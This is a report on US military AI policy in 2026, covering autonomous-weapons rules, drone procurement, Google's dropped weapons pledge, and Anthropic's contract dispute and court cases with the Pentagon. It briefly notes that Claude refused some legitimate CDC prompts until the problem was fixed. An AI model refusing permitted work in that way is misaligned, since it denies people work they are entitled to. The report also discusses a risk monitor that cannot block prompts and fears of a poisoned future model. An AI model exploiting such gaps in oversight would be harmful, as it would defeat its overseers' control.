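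Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. Horowitz, who also co-authored the automation bias experiments described earlier, told NOTUS that his team had drafted the 2023 version to adapt to new technology. He was not especially worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He is obviously attached to his own text, but his point about incentives is reasonable. A drone that picks the wrong targets is of little use to its own side, though the incentive to prevent mistakes is weaker where they harm only civilians.

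Horowitz did think that Congress could usefully write the human role in decisions about force into law. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, warned that taking people out of these decisions makes it easier to kill, and therefore easier to go to war. In *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Human Rights Watch took the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards by itself. A directive is weak protection against that because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives.

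The Senate Armed Services Committee completed its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The draft would make the senior review a legal requirement and create a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also prohibit using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. These provisions largely follow a bill by two Democrats, but the committee's Republican majority accepted them. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

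The draft also gives some detail on what "appropriate levels of human judgment" would require. Operators would have to be able to supervise weapons, intervene in or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. Weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, the kind of evidence investigators lacked in Libya. NOTUS still found the text short on what human judgement would look like. The criticism is fair, because the conditions cover controls and records but do not specify how much a person must know, or how long they must have, before a strike.

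The supervision requirement could be the most restrictive part if it is read strictly. A drone under heavy jamming can't send pictures to a supervisor or receive an order to stop, and jamming is the main reason for making drones autonomous. If the final law required supervision throughout an attack, it would exclude some weapons that the directive now allows three officials to approve, but it would change much less if it only required weapons to have the equipment for supervision.

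### Buying drones faster

While the revision was pending, the Pentagon reorganised how it buys and commands drones. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks had announced an earlier effort, Replicator, in August 2023, seven months after signing the 2023 version of the directive. Replicator aimed to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years. In *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the programme faced immense technology and staffing problems.

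The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) replaced Replicator in late 2025 and had a budget of $225 million. According to CSIS, the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for the group for fiscal year 2027, about 240 times as much. If the request were approved, the group would have to find enough drones worth buying to spend the money.

Hegseth then ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems who answers directly to the top of the department, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* at the beginning of July. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank in normal use. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026) in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Five months earlier, Hegseth had told Congress to expect only a "sub-unified"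 command, which would have been subordinate to an existing one. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the new command should help with an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technology.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set the timetable for the command. The planning team had until 4 December to send guidance to the armed forces, and has until the end of December to consult Congress about the command's purchasing powers. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The idea has some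 support in the Senate, where a committee's draft would create a similar command for robotics. It is unclear how much of the $54 billion requested for DAWG would go to the new command.

These names exaggerate how much autonomy the Pentagon is buying. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and an unmanned drone can have a pilot on the ground who chooses every target. Most of the money could go to remotely piloted and semi-autonomous weapons that don't need the senior review, so the budget doesn't show how many autonomous weapons the United States will field.

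The directive will still become harder to apply as the military buys more drones. A software update can make a semi-autonomous drone autonomous, and commanders need specific approval to use or modify it that way. Three officials could probably keep track of such changes across a few large programmes, but with many cheap models and frequent updates, the officials would depend on the services to report changes and on a testing office that may have lost most of its budget.

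### The voluntary declarations

The United States has promoted similar ideas abroad through nonbinding declarations. When 33 countries called for a treaty in early 2023, American officials replied that a ban would be premature and too narrow, and that they preferred "best practices" for all military uses of AI, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* (2023).

The United States' main proposal was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the State Department unveiled it in February 2023 at REAIM, a summit on responsible military AI hosted by the Dutch and South Korean governments in the Netherlands. Much of it resembles the directive. States that endorse it pledge to review weapons for legality, test their systems, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep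 the ability to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. The endorsers include Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not India.

The newsletter article *New Rules for Military AI* reported that both China and the United States supported the first REAIM text, a 2023 call for responsible development and use of military AI. The second summit took place in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the text.

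| Text | States endorsing it | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 by the end of 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 | No | No | No |

None of these texts is legally binding. No body inspects the signatories, and a government that ignored its promises would face only criticism. Supporters can fairly argue that this is why so many governments signed, and that a state with no review process might copy one from the declaration. But the commitments are so general that a government can usually claim to meet them already.

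The American refusal in 2026 suggests that Washington may no longer want even this. In September 2025, an expert commission advising REAIM had recommended that humans be responsible for a military AI system from design to use, and that AI never be allowed to authorise a nuclear strike. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a commentary from a Canadian think tank, compares such appeals to "screaming into the void" and contrasts them with the promise of American dominance in autonomous weapons in Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy. At the Geneva talks in September 2026, American diplomats also worked to remove safeguards that resemble parts of the Pentagon's own directive.

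## Google's withdrawn weapons pledge and the firms that build armed drones

Google promised in June 2018 not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Many AI researchers and smaller companies have made similar promises, mostly without any means of enforcing them. Other companies, such as Anduril and Helsing, sell armed drones openly and argue that democracies need them.

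### Project Maven and the protest of 2018

Maven, the system that helped plan the American strikes on Iran, began as a much narrower project. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, founded it in April 2017 with the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Its first task was to automate part of the analysis of drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. The software would detect and classify objects and alert an analyst. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, said it would start with 38 classes of objects, and hoped that one analyst could eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

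Google signed a contract to supply some of this technology in September 2017. The contract became public the following March. In April, about 3,000 employees sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, an open letter asking him to cancel the work and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* printed the letter in full.

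Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees replied that this ruled out only a few direct uses, and that the military could easily use the technology for those purposes once it had been delivered. Maven now recommends targets and munitions, which supports their general point, though the system may contain nothing that Google built.

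Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, questioned whether Google, a global company with intimate access to billions of people's lives, should use its technology to strengthen one country's military dominance.

Google reportedly told employees that the contract was worth $9 million, but leaked emails showed that its sales team expected $15 million over 18 months, and internal documents included a forecast of as much as $250 million a year, according to Engadget's *Google's military AI drone program may be more lucrative than it said* (2018).

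More than 4,600 employees eventually signed a petition against the contract and at least 13 resigned, Firstpost reported. On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The Intercept (2018) noted that Google did not promise to refuse other military AI contracts.

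### What Google ruled out, and for how long

Later that month Google published seven principles for AI and a list of applications it would not pursue. It ruled out "weapons or other technologies" if their "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". The list also excluded surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

The pledge was less than the employees had asked for. Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The words "principal purpose" also made the exclusion ambiguous. Software that finds vehicles in drone video can help rescue people or bomb them, so the exclusion might not have covered Maven itself.

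Turner (2026) writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that the principles made Google drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract in 2018. But in December 2022, with the weapons pledge still in force, Google won a share of another, worth $9 billion. Google was also free to rewrite the principles, and had promised when it introduced them to adapt its approach over time.

Google rewrote its AI principles on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the new version in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, which does not mention weapons. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had removed its promises on weapons and surveillance.

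Hassabis and Manyika gave several reasons. They said AI had become a general-purpose technology, as pervasive as mobile phones, and that governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks since 2018. They also cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership". They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together to support national security, among other aims.

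The first reason explains why a company might struggle to control how customers use its products, but not why it should be free to design weapons. The second reason is weak for weapons because the frameworks the post names, such as the American NIST Risk Management Framework, are not arms control rules. The case for the change therefore depends mostly on the argument about competition.

Google kept a requirement from the 2018 text that a project's benefits must substantially outweigh its risks. This test used to apply to risky projects that the list did not exclude outright, and now it also applies to weapons. According to Turner, Hassabis later told staff that the principles hadn't changed. Turner objects that a company that decides case by case has not committed itself to anything. That seems to describe the change correctly, although a case-by-case test can still lead to a refusal, as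 Google soon showed.

### The Pentagon agreements

In July 2025 Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. According to contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

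Google's work for the Pentagon then grew quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a chatbot service running on Gemini, Google's main family of models. In late April 2026 Google agreed to provide Gemini on classified networks, which the military uses for work such as mission planning and weapons targeting. The agreement, as quoted in The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*, lets the Pentagon use the models for "any lawful government purpose". The parties also agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons, "including target selection", without "appropriate human oversight and control".

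The contract's reference to target selection is broader than most definitions of an autonomous weapon, since it could cover software like Maven that only recommends targets. But the contract leaves "appropriate" undefined, as the Pentagon's directive does, and its "should not" wording doesn't prohibit anything. Google also has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*.

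Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, concluded that Google has to remove any safety feature in the models that prevents the government from doing something lawful. He told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that OpenAI's deal appeared to lack this requirement, but that OpenAI had published less of its contract.

Google said it still believed that nobody should use AI for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). This position sets a condition on autonomous weapons, whereas in 2018 Google refused to build weapons of any kind.

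Google still turns down some weapons work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software that would let commanders direct swarms of drones by voice. It cited a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed show the decision followed an internal ethics review.

Google seems to distinguish between building something specifically for a weapon and selling general access to a model. It named this as a factor in both versions of its principles. The distinction is reasonable when the seller can see how customers use the model, but Google can't see this on classified networks. A reviewer can reject a proposal for a drone swarm, but would not know if an officer asked Gemini to rank a list of targets.

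One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone. He was more worried that the contract would become the standard for later, more capable systems. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had announced agreements on classified networks with eight companies, including Google.

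### Why the second protest failed

More than 580 Google employees, over 20 of them directors or vice presidents, had urged Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that the company had no other way to be sure its AI would not contribute to autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The number of signatures later reached about a thousand, far fewer than in 2018. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

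Employees had lost much of their bargaining power in the meantime. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff, and that Google had made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its social network after the first protest. Some employees did not know about the deal because Google had never announced it internally. The company could also point out that its competitors had signed similar terms and that refusing carried legal and business risks.

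DeepMind's British staff began campaigning in May to form a union, which Nolan reported would be the first at a leading AI laboratory. A Google director resigned over the contracts in June (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids, resigned over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). None of this appears to have changed the agreement.

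But the first protest had a lasting effect. Turner quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven eight years earlier.

### The open letter of 2015 and the pledge of 2018

AI researchers had taken a public position before Google did. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of AI researchers signed it, along with Stephen Hawking, Musk and Hassabis. They argued mainly that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare materials, so if a major power developed them, they would become as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles and reach terrorists and dictators. The signatories asked governments to act but made no pledge about their own work.

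The institute's July 2018 pledge went further. In the wording Turner quotes, signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" work on lethal autonomous weapons, from designing them to selling or using them. More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed when it was published. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, but Google as a whole did not. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed as individuals.

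The pledge had no inspectors or penalties, and it did not define "support". Whether the Google deal counts as support depends on the definition. Turner, who worked at DeepMind until the deal, argues that anyone who builds AI for a military that wants autonomous weapons, under a contract that does not forbid them, is supporting such weapons. A signatory could answer that providing a general-purpose model is not developing a weapon, and there is no published evidence that Gemini has been built into one. Turner's reading would also make it hard for signatories to work for almost any large AI company without breaking the pledge, which some of them may have intended, but probably not all.

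Turner had asked Dean to use his influence to stop the deal. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, but he stayed at Google when it reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. He had left by early August, and Turner says no public information links Dean's departure to the contract.

Signatories might feel morally bound by the 2018 pledge and risk their reputations by breaking it, but nobody could enforce it. They seem to have understood this, because they also called on governments to pass laws.

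### Companies whose product is the weapon

Companies that make armed drones have to decide how much control to leave to a person. They use the same phrase, "human in the loop," but their public positions differ more than it suggests.

Anduril, an American company that Palmer Luckey co-founded in 2017, sells the Altius loitering munition, a smaller one called Bolt-M and an uncrewed fighter aircraft. Luckey said in 2025 that all of Anduril's weapons have a switch that lets an operator intervene. A weapon with such a switch can still choose its own targets, with the operator holding a veto. Luckey defends such weapons on moral grounds, arguing that the alternative to a smart weapon is usually a dumb one, such as a mine that can't distinguish a school bus from a tank.

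By contrast, Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of the American company Shield AI, said in 2024 that nobody in Congress wanted a weapon to make the final decision to kill by itself. Shield AI is best known for the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone, and for Hivemind, software that flies aircraft without satellite navigation or a radio link. Hivemind does not have to choose targets, so his position may do little harm to the company's business.

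The German company Helsing, founded in 2021, makes the HX-2, a strike drone with a range of up to 100 kilometres. When Helsing unveiled the drone in December 2024, the company said it could search for, re-identify and engage targets without a continuous data connection, while a human operator stayed "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. An operator "in" the loop approves an attack and one "on" the loop can only stop it, but neither can act if the connection fails after launch. The Next Web praises European companies, including Helsing, for building restrictions on use into their products. Such restrictions may limit what a drone like the HX-2 is used for, but Helsing's description doesn't make clear how autonomous the drone is.

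Auterion sells electronics and software for other manufacturers' drones. In July 2025 it announced a Pentagon contract to send 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine. The kits make a drone semi-autonomous by guiding it during the final approach to its target. Lorenz Meier, Auterion's founder, also created PX4, a free autopilot program that anyone can download and modify.

These statements describe what the companies intend more than what a customer can do with the software or how often it makes mistakes. None of the four companies could easily supervise an army that switched off a requirement for human approval during a battle.

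### Should democracies' companies build them?

The drone makers mainly argue that large numbers of cheap drones could deter China from invading Taiwan or Russia from attacking a NATO country, and that if democratic countries' best engineers refuse to help, authoritarian states will develop these weapons first. Ukraine offers some support for the deterrence argument, since it has used drones to hold off a much larger army. But pilots choose the targets for most of its drones, so its experience is better evidence for the value of cheap drones and terminal guidance than for that of weapons that select targets by themselves.

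Turner replies that even someone who accepts the need to compete with China can refuse particular uses, and that a company can sell AI to the military for missile defence without letting it be used to choose human targets. This argument is persuasive when a company writes a separate agreement for each use, but less so when it sells general access to a model, unless the contract sets limits that someone can check.

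Luckey's comparison with mines is partly fair, because a weapon that recognises tanks should be safer than one that explodes under any heavy vehicle. But armies may also use autonomous drones where they would otherwise have used a piloted drone or held fire, and the comparison doesn't cover those cases. It also holds only if the recognition works. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Ukraine's security service stopped using Altius drones in 2024 after they crashed and missed targets.

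The 2015 letter was partly right about proliferation. Russia built the V2U, its apparently fully autonomous drone, around a commercial Nvidia computer and free recognition software. It could do so without the suppliers of those parts building a weapon or breaking a pledge. Terrorists and dictators do not yet seem to have autonomous drones in the numbers that the letter's signatories feared, but the obstacles to getting them are small. This weakens both the case for relying on companies' promises and the claim that democracies can keep the technology to themselves.

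Refusing to supply a weapon also costs a company money and may not stop the weapon from being built. After Google left Maven, Palantir took over, and The Next Web puts the programme's later value at $13 billion. If Google had stayed, its employees might have influenced how Maven developed, though their failure to change the 2026 contract suggests they would have had little say. Refusal would work better if all the leading companies refused together, but each would then have a strong incentive to accept the work.

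A law would remove that incentive by applying to every company. A contract is a weaker substitute, but it is harder to withdraw than a blog post because both sides must agree to change it. Anthropic's Pentagon contract already included limits of this kind when the department demanded in early 2026 that the company remove them.

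## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied its language model Claude to the Pentagon on condition that nobody used it for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in California in August and lost in Washington in September.

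### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic signed its Pentagon contract in July 2025, alongside Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

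Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The court found that the Pentagon had not treated these two limits as a security risk before the dispute.

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks but kept these two.

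### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic did not reject autonomous weapons in principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he argued that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", so supplying them would endanger soldiers and civilians. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, and said it had not accepted.

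He also argued that without proper oversight such weapons can't be trusted to show the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. This objection is separate from the one about reliability, but better rules and technology could remove it too.

He objected to mass surveillance more on principle, calling it incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. He gave the example of the government buying, without a warrant, detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing, which AI could combine into a picture of anyone's life.

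In an essay published in January, Amodei came closer to objecting on principle to weapons too. According to the court, the essay called for "bright red lines" on both subjects to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". More reliable weapons would not remove that danger and might make it worse, since they would be more useful to a would-be dictator. In the contract talks, though, Anthropic based its argument on what Claude could and could not do safely, which the Pentagon could in theory have answered with good test results.

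The limit on weapons was also fairly narrow. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people "out of the loop entirely", which may exclude a gun whose crew can stop it from firing. The limit apparently did not cover the use of Claude in Maven during the strikes on Iran, where officers approved the targets.

### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not decide how the military uses lawful force. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and said those decisions did not belong to "unelected tech executives". The argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and if every supplier set its own conditions, a commander might have to check dozens of contracts before an attack.

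Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He thought the department was free to choose a supplier that suited it better, and he offered to help it switch. The two sides are closer than they sound. They disagree about whether a company that refuses to sell a product for one purpose is vetoing that purpose, which depends largely on whether the buyer can get the product elsewhere.

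Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the argument in more practical terms. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. No crew could do that while a missile was approaching. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and the company seems to have offered the call as a way to relax that policy in special cases. Michael was not neutral about the limit on weapons, since he is one of three officials who must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development under the Pentagon's directive.

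The Pentagon's second argument was that it might not be able to depend on Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said agreeing to use for "all lawful purposes" would keep Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations". In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its red lines.

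He pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the contractor as Palantir, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the appeals ruling by the AI news site Bot Mutiny. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

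DW reported that Parnell also said the military did not want AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or for weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon may still have refused a ban on both on the principle that no supplier should set such limits, whatever they are. Fortune (2026) raised another possibility, that the two sides meant different things by "autonomous" and "surveillance". An official might think a weapon involves a human if an officer decides to launch it, even if software then picks the target. Anthropic told Fortune that the Pentagon's last offer came with "legalese" that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will".

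### From ultimatum to lawsuit

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until the afternoon of 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. He refused publicly on 26 February.

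More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March he made the designation formal under two laws.

The two sides were still negotiating on 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

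Anthropic sued on 9 March and estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It had to file two cases because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the other designation and the orders of 27 February in the district court in California.

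The early rulings differed. On 26 March the California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the measures before her, and the administration removed its labels and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

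### Two courts, two answers

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
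| Advance notice | The constitution required it | Urgency excused the delay, and any breach of the statute did no harm |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the government, by two votes to one |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for speaking out on a matter of public concern. She relied partly on Hegseth's post, which accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and on Michael's memo, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons it posed a greater risk than before. She also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before blacklisting it.

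Lin read Section 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law and its own regulations require. Nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had considered milder measures, and the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence but came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic. Lin rejected one of the company's main claims, that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

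By then, the government's lawyers no longer argued that Anthropic could tamper with a model already running on military systems. They argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to deploy it. She also thought the government's behaviour was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, since officials had spent the spring discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newer model.

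The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the concern about future versions. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, had argued in May that the Pentagon could simply stop buying the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But the majority held that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

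Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists manipulation alongside acts such as sabotage, she read it as covering only manipulation that is deliberately subversive and deceptive, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

The different definitions explain part of the split, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the definitions don't explain the disagreement about speech. The majority's view is consistent with the timing, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years without being punished and was designated after it refused to sign. However, the government told Lin that it worried about altered models "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that signing would not have spared the company, in which case the refusal can't fully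 explain the designation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe different threats. The full court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force while the request is pending.

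### What "lawful use" permits

Other companies accepted terms that Anthropic would not. OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though OpenAI was a rival that had just won the business. Hegseth's January order covers every contract for AI services, so it should also apply to xAI.

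Google's April 2026 agreement says only that its models "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, "including target selection", without "appropriate human oversight and control". This clause is broader than Anthropic's limit because it mentions target selection, but it is advice rather than a prohibition like Anthropic's.

A "lawful use" clause would not rule out autonomous weapons, because neither international humanitarian law nor any American statute or policy bans them as a class. The clause would permit a drone that used a commercial model to find and kill people, if the drone had passed the Pentagon's senior review or received a waiver and each attack complied with the law of war.

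A clause that barred autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control would add little to existing restrictions. The Pentagon could weaken the clause by changing its own policy, without renegotiating the contract.

In practice, the Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, which can matter in cases such as surveillance. Parnell called mass surveillance of Americans illegal, while Amodei believed current law allows one form of it, based on purchased data. Both could sign a contract limited to lawful use and still have different expectations of what it allows.

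### Can a contract limit a weapon?

Anthropic can't read the prompts the military sends to Claude on classified networks, and it can't alter or switch off a model after delivery. The military version includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore called Anthropic's usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If an officer had connected Claude to an armed drone, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak, a contractor or the news.

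Asking questions carries a risk too. The executive's query about the operation abroad became one of the Pentagon's reasons for calling the company untrustworthy.

A supplier that did discover a breach could sue or withhold its next model. A lawsuit would come after the attack, and much of the evidence would be secret. Withholding the next model would leave the current one running.

A company can train a model to refuse certain requests, which is the only kind of limit that doesn't depend on watching the customer. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an American health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A military model could refuse to choose targets in the same way, but it would often lack the context to know when to refuse. For example, a request to rank the vehicles in an image could come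 from an analyst or from a drone's software. The D.C. Circuit majority also treated Anthropic's ability to shape Claude's behaviour as the reason the company was a risk.

The Pentagon has plenty of other suppliers to choose from, though switching takes some effort. It gave itself six months to remove Claude, and soon had agreements with other companies for its classified networks. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. But news reports in April said that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos, weeks after Trump told every agency to stop using the company's products. A company with a clearly better model has some bargaining power until a competitor catches up.

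Neither court held that a supplier can impose its limits on an unwilling buyer. Even Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose another company, so her ruling protects Anthropic from punishment but not from losing the work. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves suppliers in a weaker position than Lin's does. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". If that ruling stands, a cautious company might agree to every lawful use from the start, or avoid military work.

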